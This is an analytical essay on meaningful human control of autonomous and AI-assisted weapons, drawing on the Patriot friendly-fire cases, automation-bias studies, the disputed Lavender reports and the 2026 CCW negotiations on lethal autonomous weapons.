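The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 30 days of the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in all, two of them against friendly aircraft.

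| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties that ended in a mistaken engagement | 2 ÷ 41,000 | About 0.005% |
| Engagements that were mistaken | 2 ÷ 11 | About 18% |

The two figures differ so much for the same reason as in the invented district, where lorries far outnumbered launchers. An operator who knew only the first figure would trust the Patriot, but would want to look again after learning the second. The real operators could not have known either figure in advance, but they could have known that many of their own side's aircraft were flying.

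The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. It also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A US aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery that its crew mistook for an enemy one.

The crews' training made supervision harder. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted in a briefing that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

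Hawley writes that air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met by little more than "having a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its formal mode.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that this is a general pattern. They studied 28 air defence systems and several accidents, including the Patriot cases. In their view, an operator needs to understand how the system reaches its decisions, know what is happening in the airspace, and have time to question the system's recommendations. Decades of automation have eroded all three. They argue that, as a result, states have come to treat a very small human role as normal without ever openly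 agreeing to it.

The study is better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails. Accidents become public, but nobody publishes a count of the mistaken launches that operators stopped. Still, the study is a reason for caution about treating current practice as the standard for meaningful control, as Horowitz and Scharre largely did, or as a model for limits, as the ICRC has done with air defence weapons.

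Similar accidents still happen. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two friendly fighters over the Red Sea in December 2024. One fighter was hit and its crew ejected, while the other missile missed. The ship had also targeted a third fighter. The navy's investigation found that the commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. That finding is more about people than software, but a person relied on to catch a weapon's errors needs to know what is going on.

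### Experiments with aircraft and advice

To measure how common automation bias is, researchers need many people doing the same task, which accident reports don't provide. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

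Participants tried to identify aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Giving up a correct answer for the algorithm's wrong one shows automation bias. A participant who keeps a wrong answer despite the algorithm's correct advice may be showing algorithm aversion. The human analyst matters to the design because people also defer to other people.

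People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial knowledge of a subject overestimate their own competence. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the described competence of the adviser also affected the answers.

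A short introduction to AI could therefore make an operator worse at supervising it, by replacing suspicion with unfounded confidence. However, the comparison is between people who already differed in their knowledge, so it does not show what would happen to one group of soldiers as they learned more.

Very few studies have tested military personnel. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. They had reason to expect the cadets to do either better or worse, since military culture might encourage officers to rely on fast machines, while military training might teach them to use those machines with care. The cadets were less prone to bias and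 better calibrated, meaning their trust more closely matched the algorithm's reliability.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that training works. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. West Point selects its students, the cadets who responded had volunteered, and the public had taken the survey about two years earlier, before many people had much experience with chatbots. The cadets also spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey with no lives at stake, whereas the Patriot crews, who had completed full military training, were at the end of long watches in a war.

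### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations about nominal approval concern decision-support systems in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. A related system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures for attack.

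If this account is accurate, the officer's check could catch a mistake only when the software had marked a woman. It could not show that a man was a civilian with the same name as a fighter, or that someone else was now using a fighter's phone.

The army denied the central claims. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite a later newspaper investigation to suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

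It is established that the Israeli army had a system called Lavender and used software to help produce targets. The army has publicly described the Gospel as a way to produce targets quickly. The 20 seconds, the 10% error rate and the total of 37,000 rest on anonymous testimony that the army disputes, and no independent body has been able to examine the records.

In the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer, commanders knowingly accepted a low level of confidence. If so, people did control the attacks, and they are responsible for a loose standard. But an analyst who later approved each name would be applying that standard and might have no authority to apply a stricter one, so it would still be unclear how much control the analyst had.

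Software can produce targets faster than people can examine them, whether or not the disputed figure is accurate. Suppose four officers each work ten hours a day on approvals. With 40 proposals a day, they have an hour for each. With 2,000 they have 72 seconds, and with 7,200 they have 20, so their checks can become cursory without anyone ordering them to be careless. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US system Maven reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time in the war against Iran. At that speed, the number of people checking and the time they have matter as much as the software's accuracy, though this does not show that anyone approved those attacks carelessly.

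### What better supervision takes

After 2003, the US Army changed how it used the Patriot. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is sometimes wrong. The army added oversight to the decision to fire, and trainees now practise with incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But the army did not lengthen the training much, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In operational tests, the same kinds of mistake still occurred, particularly when events didn't follow the script.

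Hawley recommends letting crews learn gradually, from experience, when to trust the system, and training them on difficult cases instead of rote drills. His laboratory's team made similar recommendations soon after the war. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the team asked the army to redesign the automation so that operators could control it effectively, and to reconsider how much expertise a crew needs.

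The design of the Patriot's automatic mode mattered because it gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking over completely. The standby arrangement of 2003 was an attempt to add such a point from outside the system. In Hawley's account, it failed because making a launcher ready had the same effect as ordering it to fire. A display that showed what would happen when a launcher became ready might have prevented the mistake.

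As another safeguard, the ICRC suggests designing weapons to always alert the operator and leave enough time to intervene before they attack. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* proposes that decision-support systems may need to inform decisions at "human speed". Armed forces often buy such systems to go faster, so this would mean giving up some of that benefit.

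More time, information and training would probably help, since the British inquiry found that a lack of all three contributed to the loss of the Tornado. There is much less evidence on how much they would help. Hawley, who spent decades on the problem, became more pessimistic. He doubts that people can stay vigilant through long periods in which nothing happens, and thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

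### When waiting costs lives

Missile defence is the best argument for letting machines act quickly. The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements clearly succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the attacking missiles hurt anyone in the coalition. Hawley writes that operators who insist on deciding each engagement could be overwhelmed in a mass attack, and he also considers it a fault to trust the automation too little.

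After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to get that approval. The Patriots did not fire again in that campaign, and luckily there were no more missiles for them to intercept.

Firing quickly can be worth a high risk of error, but whether a delay is reckless or essential depends on how many people a mistake would kill. For a rough calculation, suppose a missile that gets through kills 20 people, a mistaken launch kills an aircrew of two, and waiting would bring no new information. If interceptors always work, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the track is a missile exceeds 2 ÷ (2 + 20), or about 9%. If the mistake would instead bring down an airliner with 290 people on board, the chance has to exceed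 290 ÷ (290 + 20), or about 94%.

Waiting to fire helps most when better information is about to arrive, as it probably was in the Tornado case. But the Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them.

The argument is strong for guns and interceptors that defend against incoming projectiles, which the ICRC's proposals would allow in many circumstances anyway. It does not apply to lists of suspected fighters. Someone whom software has marked as a militant seldom presents a danger that leaves only seconds to decide when he is at home asleep. An officer who has only 20 seconds to review such a target is short of time because the list is long.

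### How approval can take a weapon outside the rule

The characterization that states adopted in September 2026 depends on whether a system can work without human intervention, but it does not specify how much thought an intervention must involve. It gives some odd results when applied to the cases above.

| Use | What the person does | Covered by the characterization? |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun with an alert, well-informed crew | Watches and can stop the gun | Probably |
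| Patriot with an automatic mode, whichever mode the crew uses | Watches or authorises | Probably, because the system is capable of firing by itself |
| A hypothetical Patriot without an automatic mode, whose crew always trusts the screen | Authorises each launch | Probably not |
| Software that lists people, with 20 seconds for each approval, followed by an ordinary air strike | Approves each name | No, because the software applies no force |

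A crew using the hypothetical Patriot could have shot down the Tornado in the same way, yet removing one mode would take the weapon out of the category. The last case is the furthest from the category, although it may be the one in which machines have the most influence over who dies. The rule could also encourage manufacturers and armed forces to add an approval step for its legal effect, even if nobody had time to use it properly.

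IHL still applies to these uses, so an officer who approves names without examining them may be acting unlawfully. However, any additional measures that states agree on for LAWS would not cover these uses.

If a system counted as autonomous whenever its operator did not really think, the same weapon could be outside the category at the start of a shift and inside it eight hours later, when the operator was tired. No lawyer could review such a weapon before a force bought it. The ICRC's 2024 proposal to disregard human inputs that do not materially affect how a weapon selects or engages targets is more workable, because it concerns the input's effect and not the operator's state of mind. The proposal would clearly cover a button that does nothing, but it is less clear whether it would cover a working button that operators hardly ever use to reject a strike.

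A military force could test whether its operators exercise control when they approve strikes by mixing known false targets into an exercise, under realistic time pressure, and counting how many they reject. It would also have to count how many real targets they refuse, since an operator who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Operators who approved nearly all the false targets would be adding very little to the machine's decision. The result would hold only for similar conditions, and operators who knew they were being tested would probably pay more attention than usual. Other governments would have to trust the force's reported score unless it let them watch the exercise.

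## Can a rule require human control without defining the critical functions?

A rule can require human control without defining "identify" and "select", but something else must then specify what the rule requires. That could be a general standard of control, whose content states and courts develop over time, or limits on use, such as how large an area a weapon may search and for how long. The GGE's drafts combined both with a characterization of the weapon systems. The report it adopted in September 2026 kept the characterization and a general requirement of control, but much less of the detail.

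### Twelve munitions over a valley

Suppose a brigade expects enemy tanks to come through a valley 8 km long and 5 km wide, but has not found any yet. It launches 12 loitering munitions that search the valley for 90 minutes. Each munition recognises tanks by their shape and dives at the first match without waiting for approval. A village lies at one end of the valley. An operator watches the camera feeds and can abort a dive as long as the radio link works.

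States could define a class of weapons and then ban or limit it. The munitions, for example, are LAWS under paragraph 25 because the brigade has chosen only a category of target. One advantage of this approach is that a government lawyer can usually classify a weapon before anyone buys it. But the brigade could try to take the munitions out of the class without changing much, by making the operator approve each dive or by claiming that the tanks it expects are a "specific group" it has determined. Whether either move succeeds depends on what "select" and "determine" mean, so this approach still needs those terms defined.

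A rule could instead require forces to keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over their attacks. Such a rule needs no list of functions, and it could apply whether an operator approved each dive or software only proposed the targets. But it would not make clear whether the launch was allowed, because the phrase, like "meaningful human control", leaves each state to judge its own weapons. The brigade's government could declare that its control suited the context.

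Much of the law of armed conflict consists of standards without precise definitions. States have never put a number on "excessive" harm or "feasible" precautions, yet manuals, investigations and courts have given both words some meaning. A standard of human control can develop through practice in the same way, but only if there is evidence to judge it by. Investigators can often establish where a shell landed and who was there. To judge whether an operator controlled a weapon's dive, they would need to know what the screen showed and how long the operator had to react. Forces would have to record this information and let someone outside the unit see it.

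States could also limit use directly. To take invented figures, suppose a rule allowed each launch to search at most 10 square kilometres for at most 30 minutes and make at most four strikes, all against military objectives by nature. The brigade's plan covers 40 square kilometres, lasts 90 minutes and allows 12 strikes, so it would break three of the four limits however "selection" is defined.

The brigade could respond by dividing the valley into four boxes of 10 square kilometres and the 90 minutes into three periods, then launching one munition per box in each period. Each of the 12 launches would be within every limit, but together they would keep the whole valley under search for the full 90 minutes and could still destroy 12 tanks. This is only partly evasion if somebody makes a new decision before each launch, with fresh information and a smaller area to check. If a timer releases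 the munitions automatically, the division achieves almost nothing. The rule would therefore have to require a real human decision each time, which brings back part of the standard of control.

A rule that limits how weapons are used must also define which weapons it covers. A cruise missile may fly for two hours towards a bridge that planners have chosen, and a 30-minute limit would make no sense for it. The rule would have to exempt weapons whose specific target a person has chosen, much as the ICRC's 2021 definition does. But wrongly covering a weapon would matter less to an army under limits than under a ban, because the army could still use the weapon in a smaller area. Governments would probably accept a broader and rougher definition for limits than for a ban, although the delegations that worried about homing missiles objected to regulation as well as prohibition.

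| Approach | What states have to define | Result for the 12 munitions | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the systems, then ban or limit them | The functions, and when people have determined a target | Covered; whether the launch is lawful depends on the ban or limits | Add an approval step, or call the expected tanks a specific group |
| Require a standard of control | Very little at first | Each state judges its own launch | Declare the control sufficient |
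| Limit use directly | The figures, and which weapons they apply to | Forbidden under the invented figures | Make 12 small launches |

### Mines, lasers and cluster munitions

Earlier treaties mostly avoid describing what happens inside a weapon. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". That definition describes what sets the mine off, so nobody has to decide whether the mine selects its victim. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) borrows this formulation for its proposed ban on LAWS that target people.

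The formula also works for weapons with two modes. The ban covers a Claymore mine set off by a tripwire, but not one that a soldier fires on command. The 1997 treaty also avoids a loophole in the CCW's 1996 rules on mines by leaving out the word "primarily". Those rules covered only mines "primarily designed" for a victim to set off, so an army could argue that a mine had some other primary purpose.

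Members of the mine ban still disagree about whether it covers anti-vehicle mines with tripwires or other fuses that a person can set off. The ban has functioned despite this dispute because it clearly covers most anti-personnel mines. This precedent is less reassuring for autonomous weapons, because a much larger share of them may be borderline cases. Many modern missiles and drones can either follow a target that a person has chosen or search for one.

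The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defines the weapons it bans by their purpose. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if this is only one of their combat functions. A laser built to damage optical equipment remains lawful even though it may blind someone, and the protocol requires only feasible precautions against that. The GGE instead based its test on what a weapon can do, regardless of its purpose.

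The protocol could describe the laser only briefly because it defines the injury by a level of eyesight that a doctor can measure. Autonomous targeting leaves no such trace, since a tank looks the same after a strike whether a munition found it by itself or a pilot chose it.

The 2008 convention on cluster munitions defines them broadly but exempts some weapons with submunitions. An exempt weapon must have fewer than ten submunitions. Each must weigh more than 4 kg, have electronic mechanisms for self-destruction and self-deactivation, and be designed "to detect and engage a single target object". The ability to find its own target counts in a weapon's favour here because it makes the weapon less likely to scatter explosives over a wide area. The convention does not define "detect" or "engage", but a manufacturer could not exempt an ordinary cluster bomb by claiming that its bomblets detect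 targets, because the bomb would still fail the tests of number and weight. This suggests that states can tolerate vague verbs in a rule if the rule also sets measurable conditions.

The CCW already has a precedent for numerical limits. Its 1996 rules require at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allow no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. These limits bind China, Russia and the United States. The limits apply to one kind of device, which made agreement easier. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need separate figures for different systems, such as ship defence guns and loitering munitions.

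Clear definitions have not been enough to bring in the major military powers. States negotiated the mine ban and the cluster munitions convention outside the CCW, and China, Russia and the United States have joined neither.

### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgement"

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS used all three approaches at once. After characterizing the systems, it declared that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that their use and effects comply with international law. Control was thus a means of complying with the law and not a separate demand. The draft then listed measures that states "should" take:

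- Operate the systems under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethics.
- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
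- Make sure that people can deactivate a system in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself.
- Confine a system to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The second and fifth measures limit use, but the draft gave no figures. The brigade in the valley has set an area, a duration and a maximum number of strikes, so it could claim to have followed both measures, but so could a brigade that searched ten valleys for a day.

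Some observers found the phrase too weak, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that a few of them wanted it to emphasise that people must always retain judgement and control. By the summer of 2026, the restriction to military objectives by nature had been removed. The ICRC proposed restoring it and asked states to keep the detail in paragraph 36, on control.

On 1 September, in the last week of the talks, Human Rights Watch made a similar plea. Its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists what paragraph 36 still contained: a chain of command that lets a human assess legal and ethical questions, operational restrictions, human authority over changes to targets and missions, and a way to deactivate the weapon. The group also urged states to add "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

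The states did not follow that advice. A week later, the Chair, the United States, Brazil, Norway and the ICRC all used the phrase "control and human judgment" to describe the adopted report, according to the speech-recognition transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In that phrase, "human" describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that software exercises part of the control as long as a person exercises judgement somewhere. This may be reading too much into the word order, since Italy and France both described the same text as being about human control.

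The report's requirements for human control are fairly general. According to the Chair, it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and names some relevant measures. It also contains measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". The brigade could say that it controls the munitions indirectly, through the settings it chose before launch.

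Delegations disagreed about how useful the report is. Brazil saw in it a baseline of measures that put human control into practice. Norway thought it listed only some of the relevant measures and had yet to determine "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie". The ICRC welcomed the affirmation that people must retain control and judgement, but complained that the report mostly recalls general rules of IHL without turning them into guidance for those who develop and use the weapons.

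### What disappeared in the last week

Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that "important paragraphs" were gone. Brazil regretted the loss of clear language on prohibitions, in particular on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Ireland regretted the loss of the references to ethics and the reviews of modified systems. Norway pointed to the missing requirement that a person authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. Human Rights Watch also reports that the adopted text no longer refers to design and development.

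The table applies the main cuts to the munitions in the valley.

| Missing from the adopted report | What it could have required of the brigade or its suppliers |
|---|---|
| The specific ban on using LAWS with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Showing beforehand what the munitions might hit near the village |
| Predictability and reliability | Evidence of how often the munitions mistake other vehicles for tanks |
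| Explainability and traceability | Records from which investigators could work out why a munition dived |
| Human authorisation of material changes to missions and targets | Munitions that cannot add lorries to their targets or leave the valley by themselves |
| Legal review after modifications | A new review if an update changes how the munitions recognise tanks |

The brigade is still bound by IHL, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Panama stressed that nobody may interpret the report in a way that conflicts with existing obligations. But the loss of traceability is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to define "control" through practice, because outsiders will find it hard to learn from incidents that leave no records.

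The requirement that people authorise changes to mission parameters may have been removed in the last few hours before the group adopted its report on the night of 4 September. That afternoon, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still recording how it understood a sub-paragraph on those parameters. A week later, Norway and France both listed limits on changing them among the missing elements.

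Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* relays a Washington Post investigation into the cuts. Three people familiar with the talks said that American and Russian diplomats worked on the text for about 15 hours behind closed doors. Each delegation brought about ten lawyers. The sources said the two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the clause on ethics, and a provision that a person must check certain targets identified by AI. Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, a Korean report on the same investigation, adds that smaller delegations struggled to keep up and that neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

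At the September meeting, the United States instead attributed the gaps to the group needing more time on several issues, including when and how states should review modified systems. Norway, which wanted a stronger text, also said some measures had not reached "sufficient maturity" in time.

The accounts are partly compatible, since a delegation that objects to a measure can also keep it from maturing. Lack of time plausibly explains why technical rules on modified software were left out. It explains less well why "predictable" and "reliable" were dropped, since Brazil says they had been in all the previous versions. The anonymous sources are probably right about who pressed for the cuts, because Human Rights Watch also names Russia and the United States. Their claim about a human check is harder to confirm, because no measure in the December draft required a person to check each target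 before a strike. They may have meant the clause on a human assessing legal obligations.

### Control as each state sees it

Russia calls human control an important part of complying with IHL, but told the September meeting that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves. This is the standard-based approach with no agreement on what the standard requires. Russia could accept a duty to control the 12 munitions and then decide that switching them on satisfied it.

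According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said just before the report's adoption that its references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL. She added that they should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. The point about constant control is hardly controversial, since the ICRC does not demand it either. The claim about legal standards matters more, because if Türkiye is right, the paragraphs on control require nothing further of a commander who already complies with IHL.

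Austria fears "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". US policy shows how a national approach can change. President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, and by late September it had not published a new version, according to Segye Ilbo. The Washington Post noted that the existing directive contains provisions similar to some missing from the UN text. A government can consistently follow a rule at home and refuse to promise it abroad, but other governments can rely on it less because it remains free to change the rule.

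Armies could still give negotiators real limits to start from by describing the areas, durations and target types they allow for particular weapons. India wanted the group to be a place for states to discuss how they apply the agreed elements at home, and the United States proposed exchanges about how states carry out their IHL obligations. The proposals are voluntary, however, and Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report requires states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

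### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference "consider and endorse" the elements, without prejudging the nature of any instrument, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The dispute in November was mostly about the second recommendation.

Support for negotiations had grown during the year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, including 66 parties to the CCW. By early September, according to Human Rights Watch, there were 76 such states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. In October, a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument went before the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The committee approved it, and A News reports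 that the ICRC counted 163 states behind the call.

That number overstates support for a treaty. The call was for "an instrument", which could be binding or non-binding, and a state can vote for a resolution without accepting any particular rule. Even so, the vote shows few governments wanted to publicly defend a refusal to negotiate.

The delegations wanted different things from the conference. According to the United Nations transcript of the September meeting, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa were among those asking for a mandate to negotiate. Ireland ruled out merely renewing the old mandate. France also thought the new mandate could be for negotiations, but was ready to compromise. The United States expected to need several years and more sessions. India wanted to continue deliberating, and warned against stigmatising new technologies. Russia wanted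 the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions".

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

The conference opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that a majority supported binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. The Guardian, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, reported that more than 100 states favoured a treaty and that Russia was dragging out the talks.

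Because the CCW works by consensus, the majority could not prevail. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on "develop" instead. According to A News, the new mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. The group may recommend a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "not closed". The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity.

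"Develop" is weaker than "negotiate", but it does more than renew the previous group's task, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. The new group is supposed to produce the instrument itself. The choice of verb may make little practical difference, because one determined state can still block the result in 2028.

The conference's Swiss president told reporters that the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak. If so, the new group will mainly sort weapons into classes. The undefined verbs will then matter more than they did in a report that imposed no obligations, because a state that might have to give up a weapon has a strong reason to dispute what "select" means.

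States that tire of this have other options. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a proposed new protocol. The 70 parties that support negotiations would be enough to call one, although the conference would probably still need consensus to adopt anything. A group of states could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as others did for mines and cluster munitions.

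Singapore argued at the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out, and South Africa warned against moving the talks to another forum. Their concern is reasonable, since much of a rule's benefit depends on whether the armies that own the weapons follow it. But a treaty without those states could still stop its members from buying weapons that break its limits, and would give manufacturers who want to sell to them a reason to build in timers and area limits. It could also set the figures for area, duration and number of strikes that the GGE's December draft left out.
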